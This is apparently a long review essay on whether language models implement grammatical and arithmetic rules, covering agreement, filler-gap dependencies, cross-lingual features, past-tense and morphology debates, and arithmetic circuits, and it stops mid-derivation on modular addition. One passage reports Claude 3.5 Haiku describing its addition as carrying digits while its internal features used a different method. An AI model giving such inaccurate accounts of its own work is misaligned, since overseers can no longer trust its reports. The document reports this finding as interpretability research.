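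We get from the network to the algorithm by leaving out detail, which is close to what Locke meant by abstraction. Geiger and colleagues show that, once we have chosen the variables, three operations are enough: ignoring some variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values into one. In the small network, for example, merging values means that any position along $d$ above 0.5 counts as "plural", whether 0.9 or 1.1.

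Merging values also makes the point about the coin and the vending machine more precise. Geiger and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a bird has learned to peck at anything red. If the bird pecks at a crimson card, it is misleading to say that it pecked because the card was crimson, since it would have pecked at a scarlet one too. Similarly, the exact position along $d$ doesn't affect the verb as long as it is above the threshold.

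The account also gives Platonists a candidate for the relation that Katz and Postal found hard to describe. A network could stand in this relation to an algorithm even if the algorithm is an abstract object with no effects. An experiment can show that the relation fails, for instance when an exchange gives the wrong verb.

Millière and Buckner note that, in practice, researchers look for approximate abstraction in large models. If a network treats "walruses" as singular but makes no other agreement errors, then strictly it implements the agreement rule with an exception for "walruses". Geiger, Harding and Icard see two possible reasons to prefer the simpler rule, without the exception. It may predict new cases better, or the larger system may treat the odd answer as an error and tend to correct it. They also argue that talk of *mis*representing a noun as singular makes sense only if we can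 prefer a simple, slightly inaccurate algorithm to a complicated exact one.

Even a careful set of exchanges is usually consistent with more than one algorithm. Joshi and colleagues compare such algorithms to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, that look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. Two algorithms for agreement may both fit every exchange between sentences such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet", and may give different results only when the researcher moves the same state into a question, a relative clause or a sentence in another language.

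## Whether grammatical features are reused across constructions and languages

Suppose a researcher finds the state that marks the subject of "The keys to the cabinet" as plural. If the same state marks "dogs" and "children" as plural, the model reuses it across words, so it is more than a stored fact about one noun. If it also helps the model choose "these" over "this", the model reuses it across constructions, not just for choosing verb forms. If it has the same effects in French, the model reuses it across languages, so it isn't tied to English words or endings.

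In all three cases, the model might be reusing only the category "plural" and not the agreement rule, since many separate rules could start from that category. In the past tense, for example, English verbs don't agree with their subjects ("the key fell", "the keys fell"), while German verbs do ("der Schlüssel fiel", "die Schlüssel fielen"). A model that writes both languages correctly can use the same state for plural subjects in both, but it needs different rules for past-tense verbs. To show that a model reuses a rule, a researcher would have to find a common factor, in Davies's sense, behind the step from the category to the verb.

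### Different kinds of agreement

English verbs agree with their subjects, words such as "this" and "these" agree with the noun that follows (determiner-noun agreement), and "itself" and "themselves" agree with the noun they refer back to (anaphor agreement). *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025) looked for all three in seven open models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion weights. It used BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs such as "The cats licked themselves" and "The cats licked itself", with 1,000 pairs for each of 67 grammatical phenomena.

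For each phenomenon, they recorded the activation of every unit in the residual stream after each layer, at the end of each sentence. They then kept the 1 percent of units whose activations differed most reliably in size between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. GPT2-XL has 48 layers of 1,600 units, so 1 percent is 768. Two random sets of 768 would share about eight units.

When the researchers split the pairs for one phenomenon in half and selected units from each half separately, the two sets had between 63 and 95 percent of their units in common, depending on the phenomenon. As a control, they labelled grammatical sentences "grammatical" or "ungrammatical" at random, and the overlap fell to 1 percent. The same units therefore respond to a phenomenon in different sentences with different words. The overlap between phenomena was smaller:

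| Sets of units compared | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Two tests of determiner-noun agreement | 69% |
| Two tests of subject-verb agreement | 40% |
| Two tests of anaphor agreement | 23% |
| Two different kinds of agreement | 15–23% |
| Agreement and a replaced noun or verb, with no grammatical error | 13% |
| Agreement and a phenomenon of another kind | 6–8% |

Kryvosheieva and colleagues conclude that agreement is a meaningful category for these models. Other groupings that linguists use, such as quantifiers, had almost no units in common. The fifth row somewhat weakens the conclusion about agreement. It shows a control in which the researchers replaced a noun or verb with another of similar length and frequency, so that only the meaning changed. The control's overlap with agreement is only slightly lower than the overlap between different kinds of agreement, and about twice the overlap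 with other grammatical phenomena. Some of the supposed agreement units may simply respond to a word that fits its sentence badly.

The method also can't find a feature for "plural". A unit that only marked the subject as plural would be equally active in "The keys are" and "The keys is", so it would not be among the 1 percent. The selected units respond to a mismatch, and they do so at the end of the sentence, when the model no longer has to predict the verb.

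To test whether the units matter, Kryvosheieva and colleagues set each phenomenon's own units to zero and checked how often the model still gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability. Accuracy fell by 7.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.7 points for random units. The effect ranged from 20.9 points in Gemma-3-4B to 0.8 in a DeepSeek model. When the units were set to an average activation instead of zero, accuracy fell by 7.9 points, compared with 5.8 for random units. These tests removed all the units for one phenomenon and measured accuracy on that same phenomenon. A test of a common rule would remove only the units shared by subject-verb and anaphor agreement and check whether both fail. The researchers acknowledge that causal tests of this kind are still needed to establish how important the shared units are.

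### Questions, clefts and relative clauses

In "I wonder what the lion ate", the object of "ate" is "what", which has moved to the front of its clause. Linguists call "what" the filler and the empty place after "ate", where the object would normally be, the gap. "It was the gazelle that the lion ate", called a cleft, also has a filler ("the gazelle") and a gap. Many linguists think the two sentences involve the same dependency between filler and gap, although they look different.

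*Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald, 2025) tested whether the dependency is also the same inside a model, using a version of Pythia with 1.4 billion weights. The study covered seven constructions, counting questions after "know" and after "wonder" separately. It also estimated how common the constructions are by counting them in 16,622 English sentences from the web.

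| Construction | Beginning with a filler | Occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| Relative clause | The boy who the man liked | 504 |
| Embedded question | I know who the man liked; I wonder who the man liked | 308 |
| Main question | Who did the man like | 82 |
| Cleft | It was the boy that the man liked | 20 |
| Pseudo-cleft | Who the man liked | 6 |
| Topicalisation | Actually, the boy the man liked | 6 |

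Each beginning has a partner without a filler. A full stop should follow "I know who the man liked", while "I know that the man liked" needs an object such as "him". The researchers used distributed alignment search to find a single direction that carries this difference, then copied the value along that direction from the sentence with a filler into the sentence without one. If the direction is right, the model should now favour a full stop after "I know that the man liked". For the important test, they learned the direction from all the constructions except one and then used it on the one left out.

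A direction might pass the test just by making full stops more probable, so the researchers included a control in which what comes next depends on the verb. "Ran" can end a sentence, while "liked" needs an object. Their other control, subject-verb agreement, is easier to pass, because there is no obvious reason for a direction that affects full stops to turn "is" into "are". At every position in the one-clause sentences, the direction had significantly more effect on the construction left out than on either control.

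The researchers measured the effect on a logarithmic scale, where zero means that the exchange changed nothing. Their regression coefficients imply these average scores:

| Construction used for the test | Exchange at the filler | Exchange at the verb |
|---|---|---|
| Included in the search, filler of the same kind | 4.0 | 11.6 |
| Included in the search, filler of the other kind | 1.2 | 7.1 |
| Left out of the search, filler of the same kind | 2.0 | 10.8 |
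| Left out of the search, filler of the other kind | 0.5 | 6.8 |

The two kinds of filler are people ("who") and things ("what"). At the verb, the score changes little if the construction is left out of the search, so by that point the model seems to use nearly the same state for all the constructions. At the filler, leaving the construction out halves the score. The difference between people and things matters at both the filler and the verb, although the usual account of English gaps doesn't mention it.

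This is better evidence for a reused rule than the overlap between agreement units, because the exchange affects what the model predicts next in a construction that was not used in the search. Later layers must therefore respond to the state similarly in clefts and questions, although separate components could respond to it in each.

The sharing is also uneven. Directions learned from common constructions tended to transfer somewhat better, and rare constructions tended to benefit more from directions learned elsewhere. Boguraev and colleagues suggest that the model develops a separate mechanism for each common construction and handles rare ones with the mechanisms of similar, more common ones. But relative clauses are the most common construction and their direction transferred poorly, while topicalisation is rare and gained little from the others. The researchers attribute both exceptions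 to how little these constructions resemble the rest. This is plausible, but with so few constructions it is easy to find an explanation after the fact. If their account is right, the model has a family of related mechanisms rather than one rule for all gaps.

Longer sentences suggest the same thing. English allows a filler to belong to a later clause, as in "I know who the nurse said that the man liked". Directions learned from one-clause sentences worked up to "nurse", where the model can't yet tell that a second clause is coming. They lost much of their effect at "said" and recovered only gradually, to above chance at "liked". The state for an unresolved filler doesn't seem to persist in the same form across clauses, whereas unit 776 in the LSTM that Lakretz and colleagues studied kept the subject's number nearly constant until the verb.

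### An objection from islands

The linguists Jeffrey Lidz and Katherine Howitt argue that transfer between such similar constructions is too easy a test. They are more interested in islands, the parts of a sentence that a filler can't come from. "You heard the rumour that the lion ate the gazelle" is fine, but "What did you hear the rumour that the lion ate?" is not, even though its meaning is easy to guess. The same restriction applies to clefts and to "tough" constructions such as "The gazelle was easy for the lion to eat", in which the subject is understood as the object of the last verb. Linguists explain this by supposing that people represent all these dependencies in the same format. A model that learns only from word patterns would need either enough examples of each construction or some way to recognise what the constructions have in common.

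In a 2024 experiment, Howitt and colleagues gave networks extra training on one construction and tested them on others. Boguraev and colleagues report that the networks were LSTMs and summarise the results as showing little generalisation. After training on grammatical clefts, a network's predictions reflected island constraints in clefts, but the training caused them to no longer do so in "tough" constructions. A person with one rule for both constructions would not be expected to make this mistake.

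The result is evidence against a shared rule for islands, but it doesn't show that the network processed the two constructions separately. If it had done so entirely, training on clefts should not have affected "tough" constructions. The network may have used a shared mechanism for both, which the training changed in the wrong way. The cause may also have been ordinary interference, since further training can change any of a network's weights and disturb abilities unrelated to clefts. Exchanging activations between the two constructions, before and after the extra training, might distinguish these explanations.

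Lidz and Howitt also object that the transfer in Pythia depends on how similar the seven constructions look. The objection has some merit, since the researchers built all the sentences from templates whose positions line up, included no "tough" constructions, and found more transfer between constructions with similar properties. But the control with "ran" and "liked" had the same layout and the same possible next words, and transferred less, so the layout can't be the whole explanation. Moreover, the Pythia experiment tests whether the model predicts a gap after a filler, while the LSTM experiment tests whether the network has learned where a gap is forbidden. A network could have a general rule for predicting gaps and have learned the restrictions on them only piecemeal.

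Futrell and Mahowald, replying to many critics, including Lidz and Howitt, concede that models' representations "do not always generalize as we think humans do". But they deny that models therefore have no linguistic structure, and warn against treating the limits of present research as limits in principle. This is a fair answer to the view that models have learned only surface patterns. The narrower question about islands is whether models group constructions as people do, and a model with real grammatical structure may still group them differently.

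### Plural in many languages

Features for number, gender and tense seem to be shared more widely. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) compared Llama-3-8B, trained mainly on English, with Aya-23-8B, designed for 23 languages. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of each model, using mostly English text. They also trained a probe for each grammatical concept in each language that marks it, then identified the 32 autoencoder features that most influenced each probe.

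The lists for the same concept in different languages overlapped by up to 50 percent. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages with grammatical gender. Each autoencoder has 32,768 features, so two random lists of 32 would share only 0.03 features on average. As a stricter comparison, the multilingual features of different concepts overlapped by 13.9 percent on average. Masculine gender and singular number overlapped by 40.6 percent, which the researchers attribute to words that express both, such as the French pronoun "il".

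Removing every feature that mattered in at least two languages reduced the probes' average accuracy in Llama to 61 percent. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of those features reduced it to 64 percent, so that quarter accounted for most of the drop. But the researchers had chosen the features for their influence on the probes, so the result shows what the probes depend on. Brinkmann and colleagues noticed that some features with a large effect on a probe had no comparable effect on the text the model wrote.

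They therefore also changed features while the model translated between English, French, German and Turkish. The sentences included pairs like "The parents near the cars were" and "The parent near the cars was". Setting a single feature to a multiple of its highest normal activation was often enough to change the translation's number, gender or tense, and rarely affected the other two. For some concepts, one feature wasn't enough. The researchers also had to adjust the strength for each concept and language, and some settings produced nonsense. They would probably have needed less adjustment if the feature had exactly the same function in every language.

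These experiments are better evidence for a reused category than for a reused rule. After a plural subject, the model has to write "sont" in French and "sind" in German, so the last step must depend on the language. The model could first use a shared step from "plural subject" to "plural verb", then choose the form of the verb. Or each language could have a separate mechanism that responds to the same plural feature. Changing that feature would alter the verb in either case. In work that Brinkmann and colleagues cite, Javier Ferrando found that the mechanisms for subject-verb agreement are consistent across languages, which bears more directly on the rule.

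The units that respond to agreement errors are less widely shared. In Gemma-3-4B, Kryvosheieva and colleagues found an average overlap of 10 percent between agreement phenomena in English and Russian, and of 2.2 percent between English and Chinese, where chance is 1 percent. The low figure for Chinese is to be expected, since Chinese verbs don't agree with their subjects and the Chinese tests concerned pronouns and the classifiers that link numerals to nouns. For subject-verb agreement alone, the overlap ranged from 72 percent between Czech and Serbo-Croatian to zero between Tamil and Breton. Across 57 languages, pairs with more similar grammar shared more units.

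Neither a single rule for all languages nor a completely separate rule for each would predict such a range. The two studies may also have looked at different stages of processing. Brinkmann and colleagues studied the middle layer, whereas the English units for subject-verb agreement were mostly in the final layers, where the model is close to choosing a word. A model could recognise plurals in much the same way in every language and then handle verb forms separately for each language. Nobody has yet tested this with both methods on one model.

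### A direction for grammaticality

A model might also have a more general direction that separates grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, whatever the mistake. But ungrammatical sentences are usually improbable too, and language models learn to estimate probability, so a direction that seems to represent grammaticality might represent probability instead. An ungrammatical sentence can, however, be more probable than a grammatical one. "The key to the cabinets are on the table" contains a common mistake and is probably more likely to occur than a correct but odd sentence about a key too rusty to fit its keyhole.

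Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, use this contrast to introduce their experiment. They took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and damaged a copy of each by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They then trained a linear probe to distinguish the originals from the damaged copies, using activations at the end of the sentence, in six models with between one and nine billion weights. The training data contained no errors designed to test particular rules, but the probe worked on such errors in BLiMP. In Gemma-2-9B, these were the shares of pairs in which each measure favoured the grammatical sentence:

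| BLiMP pairs | Probe | Probability (per piece of text) |
|---|---|---|
| All phenomena | 88% | 75% |
| Subject-verb agreement | 95% | 83% |
| Filler-gap dependencies | 83% | 67% |

In OLMo-3-7B, the probe was only about one point better than probability overall. When both sentences were grammatical and only one was plausible, as with "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle", probability did better than the probe. Across BLiMP, the correlation between probe score and probability ranged from 0.23 to 0.31, depending on the model. The probe therefore doesn't simply measure probability, although the same activations contain a good deal of information about it.

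Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, tested the distinction more directly in 25 models. Their probe is a single direction, the difference between the average activations for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences:

$$\theta = \mu_{\text{grammatical}} - \mu_{\text{ungrammatical}}$$

After subtracting the average activation, they counted a sentence as grammatical if its dot product with $\theta$ was positive. To separate grammaticality from probability, they computed $\theta$ from the least probable fifth of the grammatical sentences and the most probable fifth of the ungrammatical ones. This is a stronger control than a low correlation because it reverses the usual relation between grammaticality and probability, so a direction for high probability would point the wrong way. No model lost more than 3.2 percentage points of accuracy.

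They also computed a direction $\phi$ for properties such as plausibility and truth, and removed the part of $\theta$ that lies along it:

$$\theta_{\phi} = \theta - \frac{\theta \cdot \phi}{\lVert \phi \rVert^2}\,\phi$$

This made little difference. But the probe stopped working when $\phi$ was the average direction for a sample of other grammatical phenomena, so the directions for different phenomena must have much in common.

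Directions computed from one phenomenon usually worked on others in the larger models. In Llama-3.1-8B they worked for 94 percent of the combinations, compared with 8 percent in the smallest Pythia. A direction counted as working if it did at least five points better than a probe with shuffled labels, which is a modest standard. In the five models that Li and Kim chose for their strong results, successful English probes averaged about 67 percent accuracy, where guessing would give 50, so a direction can apply across phenomena and still give a weak signal about any one sentence.

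Some models also reuse grammatical features across languages. In the two Llama models, directions from English worked almost as well for German, French, Russian, Hebrew and Chinese as directions from those languages, but they worked much less well in OLMo-7B and Qwen3-4B. Wang and colleagues found that their English probe usually outperformed probability in six other languages. Probes trained on those languages transferred less well, perhaps because English dominates the training data.

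Separate mechanisms for agreement and for gaps could both affect a direction for grammaticality, which is neither a category like "plural" nor a rule. The direction's generality therefore doesn't show that the mechanisms have anything else in common. Kryvosheieva and colleagues found no unit that was among the top 1 percent for all 67 phenomena, perhaps because the mechanisms are mostly separate, or because the common direction is spread over so many units that none stands out.

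Li and Kim found that the signal appears at the word that makes a sentence ungrammatical and not at the word before, but they don't establish how it arises. In "The keys to the cabinet is", the model can register the error only if an earlier step has related "is" to "keys". If the model has an agreement rule, it would be in that step, which could work the same way for every noun or depend on memorized combinations of particular words.

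## Rules, memorised cases and heuristics

A model that chooses the right verb could rely partly on a general rule and partly on word combinations it has memorised. Researchers began debating whether a network can have part of a rule before the transformer existed. The debate started with the English past tense, because most verbs add "-ed" but many of the most common ones, such as "go" and "come", have forms that speakers learn one by one.

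### The past-tense dispute

In 1986, David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained a small network to produce the past tense of English verbs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*, they began with a set containing many irregular verbs, then moved on to 460 verbs, most of them regular. The network learned these in about 200 rounds of training and did fairly well on verbs it had not seen. It also picked up patterns among irregular verbs, such as "send"/"sent" and "build"/"built". Partway through training, it produced forms like "broked", as children do, but further training corrected them. The same weights handled regular and irregular verbs, although nobody had given the network a rule for the regular ones or a list of exceptions.

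Steven Pinker and Alan Prince objected in 1988 that the network did badly on some new regular verbs. They took this as a sign that networks can match patterns but can't master a general rule. Someone who has the "-ed" rule can apply it to any new verb, even one that doesn't sound like any verb they know. A network that works by similarity has little basis for forming the past tense of such a verb. Pinker later defended a dual-mechanism theory, in which speakers use a rule for regular forms and memory for irregular ones.

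Some of the objections applied only to how this network coded sounds. It received each verb as an unordered set of overlapping groups of three sounds. Pinker and Prince pointed out that the Australian language Oykangand has two words, "algal" and "algalgal", that contain exactly the same groups (#al, alg, lga, gal and al#, where # marks the edge of the word). No network could tell them apart with this coding, but a network that reads the sounds in order could. Poor coding may also explain some of the failures on new regular verbs. The claim that similarity cannot replace a rule is more general, and researchers can now test it on language models.

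### Invented adjectives

Agreement is a poor test of this claim because it is so regular that a rule and a comparison with remembered examples predict the same verb. In *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024) studied the nouns that English makes from adjectives, which are less regular. Adjectives in "-able" mostly take "-ity" ("availability") and those in "-ish" take "-ness" ("selfishness"), but those in "-ive" and "-ous" can take either. They invented 50 adjectives with each of the four endings, none of which occurred in the training text of GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, and recorded which of the two possible nouns GPT-J made more probable.

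They gave the same adjectives to two psychological models fitted to GPT-J's training text. One extracts rules from pairs of words and applies the most accurate rule that fits. The other stores every example and chooses the ending whose examples have the greatest total similarity to the new word. Each model had a type-based version, which counted every word once, and a token-based version, which gave frequent words more weight. The table shows how often each version matched GPT-J's choice.

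| Invented adjective | Rules, types | Rules, tokens | Similarity, types | Similarity, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "tegornable" and others in "-able" | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| "friquish" and others in "-ish" | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| "cormasive" and others in "-ive" | 65.8% | 66.2% | 62.2% | 68.8% |
| "momogorous" and others in "-ous" | 65.7% | 61.3% | 61.0% | 70.3% |

The regular endings don't distinguish the models. For the variable endings, the token-based similarity model, which weights similarity by word frequency, matches GPT-J most closely. For "pepulative", the rule models predict "pepulativity", because their rule is that adjectives in "-tive" take "-ity". GPT-J favours "pepulativeness", as the token-based similarity model does, probably because "manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times in the training text and "manipulativity" only 26 times. But for "-ive" adjectives,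 the similarity model's advantage over the token-based rule model isn't statistically significant, and even the best model's predictions differ from GPT-J's about three times in ten.

Hofmann and colleagues conclude that GPT-J handles none of the endings by rule, although a dual-mechanism theory would suggest a rule for the regular ones. They reasoned that a rule would apply equally to rare and frequent words, so they compared nouns that occurred up to ten times in the training text with nouns that occurred more than a hundred times. GPT-J favoured the correct form more strongly for the frequent nouns, whatever the ending, though the proportional increase was smallest for the most regular endings.

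That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Suppose a rule and a memory of the particular word both contribute to the log odds of the correct noun:

$$\text{preference} = r + m$$

Suppose a rule's contribution $r$ to the preference for an ending is 10 for a very regular ending and 4 for a less regular one, and memory adds nothing for a rare word and 2 for a frequent one. From rare to frequent words, the preference then rises from 10 to 12 (20 percent) for the first ending and from 4 to 6 (50 percent) for the second. Hofmann and colleagues found this pattern, yet in this example a rule operates in every case. Their result therefore counts against an explanation that uses only a rule, but not against one that combines a rule with memory.

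It is also unclear whether a competent speaker ought to have a rule for "-ive". When 22 native speakers chose between the invented nouns, the similarity model that counted types matched their majority choices best, at 76 percent for "-ive" and 64 percent for "-ous". GPT-J matched 63 and 50 percent, and the newer GPT-4 only 44 and 40 percent. People seem to be less influenced than the two GPT models by how often they have met each word, but their choices don't seem much more rule-based.

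### German words for "the"

The German definite article is a better test case because its rule has no exceptions. The correct article depends on the noun's gender and its case, which marks its role in the sentence, such as subject or possessor. The singular has twelve combinations of gender and case but only six articles.

| Case | Masculine | Neuter | Feminine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominative | der | das | die |
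| Accusative | den | das | die |
| Dative | dem | dem | der |
| Genitive | des | des | der |

Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold (2026), in *Understanding or Memorizing?*, used the fact that German has the same article for several combinations of gender and case. They calculated how to change a model's weights so that it would favour a different article in one combination, such as "die" instead of "der" for feminine nouns in the genitive. They then made a small change of this kind and checked its effect on all the other combinations. If the model works with gender and case, the change should affect only that combination or grammatically related ones. If it works with memorised links between words and contexts, the change should also affect other places where "der" is correct, even for unrelated grammatical reasons.

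They found a mixture in six models with up to 3.2 billion weights. In GermanBERT, a change to the weights based on feminine accusative "die" and genitive "der" raised the probability of "die" by 1.85 percentage points for feminine genitive nouns, and by 0.66 points for masculine nominative nouns, which differ in both gender and case. Most probabilities moved by less than one point, because the researchers kept the weight changes small enough not to damage the model's general ability. Changes for the same pair of articles also affected many of the same weights. Among the thousand most affected weights, the highest overlap between two such changes averaged 75 to 90 percent across the models, compared with 39 percent for changes that involved different articles.

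Drechsel and colleagues conclude that the models rely at least partly on memorised associations. The results make it unlikely that each combination of gender and case has separate weights. But a model with a perfect rule for gender and case would also produce "der" for three combinations, and its last steps could use the same weights each time. Altering those weights would affect all three, just as a broken segment in a calculator's display affects every answer that contains a certain digit. Researchers could test whether the earlier steps use gender and case by exchanging the states that carry them, as in the experiments on agreement. The clearest spillover appeared in every model except the largest, a version of Llama, so the result may not hold for larger models.

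### A bag of heuristics

In arithmetic, unlike grammar, everyone agrees on the rule, and a researcher can test every pair of small numbers. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studies how four language models solve problems such as 226 − 68. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers, or 1.5 percent, were enough for most of the model's arithmetic performance. When the researchers plotted each neuron's activation against the two numbers, 91 percent of these neurons fitted a simple description. For instance, one is active when the answer to a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and others respond to even numbers or particular digits.

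Solving the problem takes several such neurons. Suppose one neuron favours answers from 150 to 180, another favours those from 140 to 160, and a third favours those ending in 8. 158 is the only answer all three favour. Nikankin and colleagues call this combination a "bag of heuristics", and place it between an algorithm and memorised answers.

When the researchers switched off the neurons for one heuristic, accuracy on the problems it applied to fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 percent, and it fell less on other problems. The problems the model got wrong had, if anything, more applicable heuristics than those it got right, but the heuristics gave the correct answer slightly less total support. In Pythia-6.9B, heuristics already accounted for most of the accuracy at the earliest stage of training examined. *Language Models Are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* (Deng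 et al.) describes a similar development in multiplication, where models first learn shortcuts that depend on few of the input symbols and later add more complex ones.

Llama3-8B reads any number up to 1,000 as a single piece of text, so it can't simply line up the digits in columns as a child does at school. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that models reading one digit at a time may work differently.

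### How Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59

Heuristics can also combine into what amounts to a method. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model uses two parallel paths. One estimates the sum, using features for adding "something near 36" to "something near 60", and gets a result near 92. The other uses only the last digits. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 leads to one for answers ending in 5. Together the two paths give 95.

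A rough estimate is enough because, in simplified terms, the model only has to find the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. That is 95, which is 3 away, while 85 is 7 away. This method gives the right answer whenever the estimate is off by less than 5, without carrying a digit between columns. An estimate of 89 would be off by 6 and give 85, which is ten too low. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, had already found a similar split, with some layers mainly approximating the size of the answer and others mainly computing remainders.

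When asked how it had got 95, Claude replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is the textbook method, but the features that produced the answer were the same as before. The model had learned to explain addition from people's explanations, but had learned to add in some other way.

The feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 was also active in texts that don't mention addition. In a table of astronomical observations, it was active where the model had to predict the end of a period that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes. In a list of references, it helped to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The model also uses its features for 4 + 5 to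 work out (4 + 5) × 3, where 9 is an intermediate result.

### Adding months as numbers

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B reuses ordinary addition to answer questions about months. When asked which month is six months after August, the model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. The researchers had expected it to move around a circle of twelve months, since it represents the months in a circle. The model uses the same 28 neurons in one layer for ordinary sums, months, weekdays and hours.

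Each group of these neurons computes the remainder of the sum after division by 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. Together, the remainders identify the sum. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* gives the example of 6 + 8. Dividing 6 and 8 by 2 leaves remainders of 0 and 0, which add up to 0. Dividing them by 5 leaves 1 and 3, which add up to 4. Dividing them by 10 leaves 6 and 8, which add up to 14, and dividing 14 by 10 leaves 4.

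Feucht and colleagues tested this by moving states between tasks. When they took the state for the sum from "6+8=" and put it into a question about months, the model usually answered "February". Conversely, when they put the state from a question about six months after August into an ordinary sum, the model answered 14, and sometimes 114. It could give 114 because all six divisors also divide 100, so 14 and 114 leave the same remainders.

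Accuracy on ordinary sums fell from 95 to 24 percent when the 28 neurons were switched off, but only to 86 percent when all the other neurons in the layer were switched off instead. The neurons in each group combine to give the correct remainder for many different pairs of numbers, and later layers can use the result to give a month as well as a number, so the neurons are parts of a general procedure for addition. Nikankin and colleagues might still describe some of them as heuristics, since a neuron that responds to odd sums can't add by itself. The account of a general procedure is incomplete, because the researchers could control the answer by changing the remainders directly only if they made them much stronger than normal.

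### A small table used everywhere

Claude's path for last digits is a small table of memorised answers. Nothing in the table itself connects the entry for 6 and 9 with the entry for 7 and 9. It is unclear whether the table should count as a rule or a list.

An addition table for single digits needs 55 entries if order doesn't matter. There are 10,000 ways to add two numbers from 0 to 99, and the entry for 6 and 9 applies to 200 of them, including 36 + 59 and 19 + 86. If someone changed that entry, the last digit of all 200 answers should change. By Davies's standard, the entry is a common cause for those 200 sums, whereas each entry in Block's look-up machine applies to only one input. A list of facts about digits can therefore work as a set of general rules for adding larger numbers.

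The method children learn at school also depends on a memorised table of this kind. The agreement rule is itself a table with only two entries, but each covers countless subjects, so a network that follows the rule must be able to recognise singular and plural subjects in new cases. In the references, the model had to work out that the year depends on a sum, and which numbers to add, before it could use the table. The Anthropic researchers say they don't yet understand how it does this.

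### Having part of a rule

A network may have a rule that covers only some of the cases it should. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, 2025) describes models that use only the next column to the right to determine whether to carry a digit. This usually works for two numbers, but it fails when the digits in that column add up to 9, as 10 of the 100 possible pairs do. In 147 + 255 and 147 + 251, for example, only the last column shows whether the answer begins with 4 or 3. With three numbers, the next column leaves the carry undecided if its digits add up to 8, 9, 18 or 19, as they do in 200 of the 1,000 possible combinations. The models therefore have a general rule, but it is narrower than addition.

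A model can answer a question wrongly even when its rule covers the case, because another step may fail. Llama-3.1-8B answered 82 percent of questions about months correctly when the interval was at most a year, and most of its mistakes came when the answer ran past December. It had particular trouble with questions such as which month is twenty months after October. When Feucht and colleagues moved the model's internal state from questions it had got wrong into ordinary sums, it produced the correct total (for the October question, 10 + 20 = 30) in 63 percent of cases. The model had often added correctly but failed to convert the total to a month, in this example 30 to June.

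A rule can also cover every case but hold only approximately, which is how Davies thought many networks relate to theories. An approximate step can still lead to an exact answer. Claude's estimate of 92 for a sum of 95, for example, only has to be close enough for the last digit to determine the answer. Similarly, a state that represents plural subjects slightly differently for each noun can still produce "are" every time if it always stays above the threshold.

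Finally, a rule and a memorised case can both affect the same output. Suppose that in a network for the past tense, the regular pattern adds 3 to the log odds of "goed" against "went", while memory of the word "went" subtracts 5. The network writes "went" even though the rule still affects the odds. If the regular pattern had become strong before the memory did, the network would have written "goed" for a time, much as Rumelhart and McClelland's network produced "broked". Like "a rule with slips", this explanation requires two causes that a researcher could separate, for instance by removing the memory and seeing whether "goed" appears. Hofmann and colleagues did not look inside GPT-J, so their results don't show whether it has two such causes.

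If a network can possess a rule partially, that would explain some of the disagreement about language models. Futrell and Mahowald write that today's models "do not rely purely on shallow heuristics", which is compatible with the models relying on them some of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise raises the possibility that symbolic processing in the human brain is a matter of degree. But a single number for the degree would hide important differences. One network might have a mechanism that produces perfect agreement for half of all nouns, and guess for the rest. Another might have a mechanism that supplies half of the preference for the correct verb with every noun, while memory supplies the other half. Given a noun that was in neither network's training data, the second network would still favour the correct verb, but less strongly, while the first might guess.

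## Whether two networks can have the same rule

Two networks can both have a complete rule and still work differently. The LSTM that Lakretz and colleagues studied and pythia-1b both make verbs agree with their subjects, but by different mechanisms. Nobody has a complete description of either mechanism, so to work out whether two such networks have the same rule, it helps to start with addition modulo 113, an exact rule that small networks learn perfectly.

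Adding modulo 113 means adding two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more. For example, 70 + 60 = 130, so the answer is 17. There are only 12,769 possible problems, so researchers can test a network on all of them.

### Adding by turning

Suppose the numbers from 0 to 112 sit at equal distances around a circle, about 3.19° apart. Then 70 is at 223.0° and 60 is at 191.2°. The angles add up to 414.2°, which is a full turn plus 54.2°, the position of 17. There is no need for a separate step to subtract 113, because a full turn leads back to the same place.

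A network can store a point on the circle as two activations, the cosine and sine of its angle. With $w = 2\pi/113$, a standard identity gives the cosine of the combined angle:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

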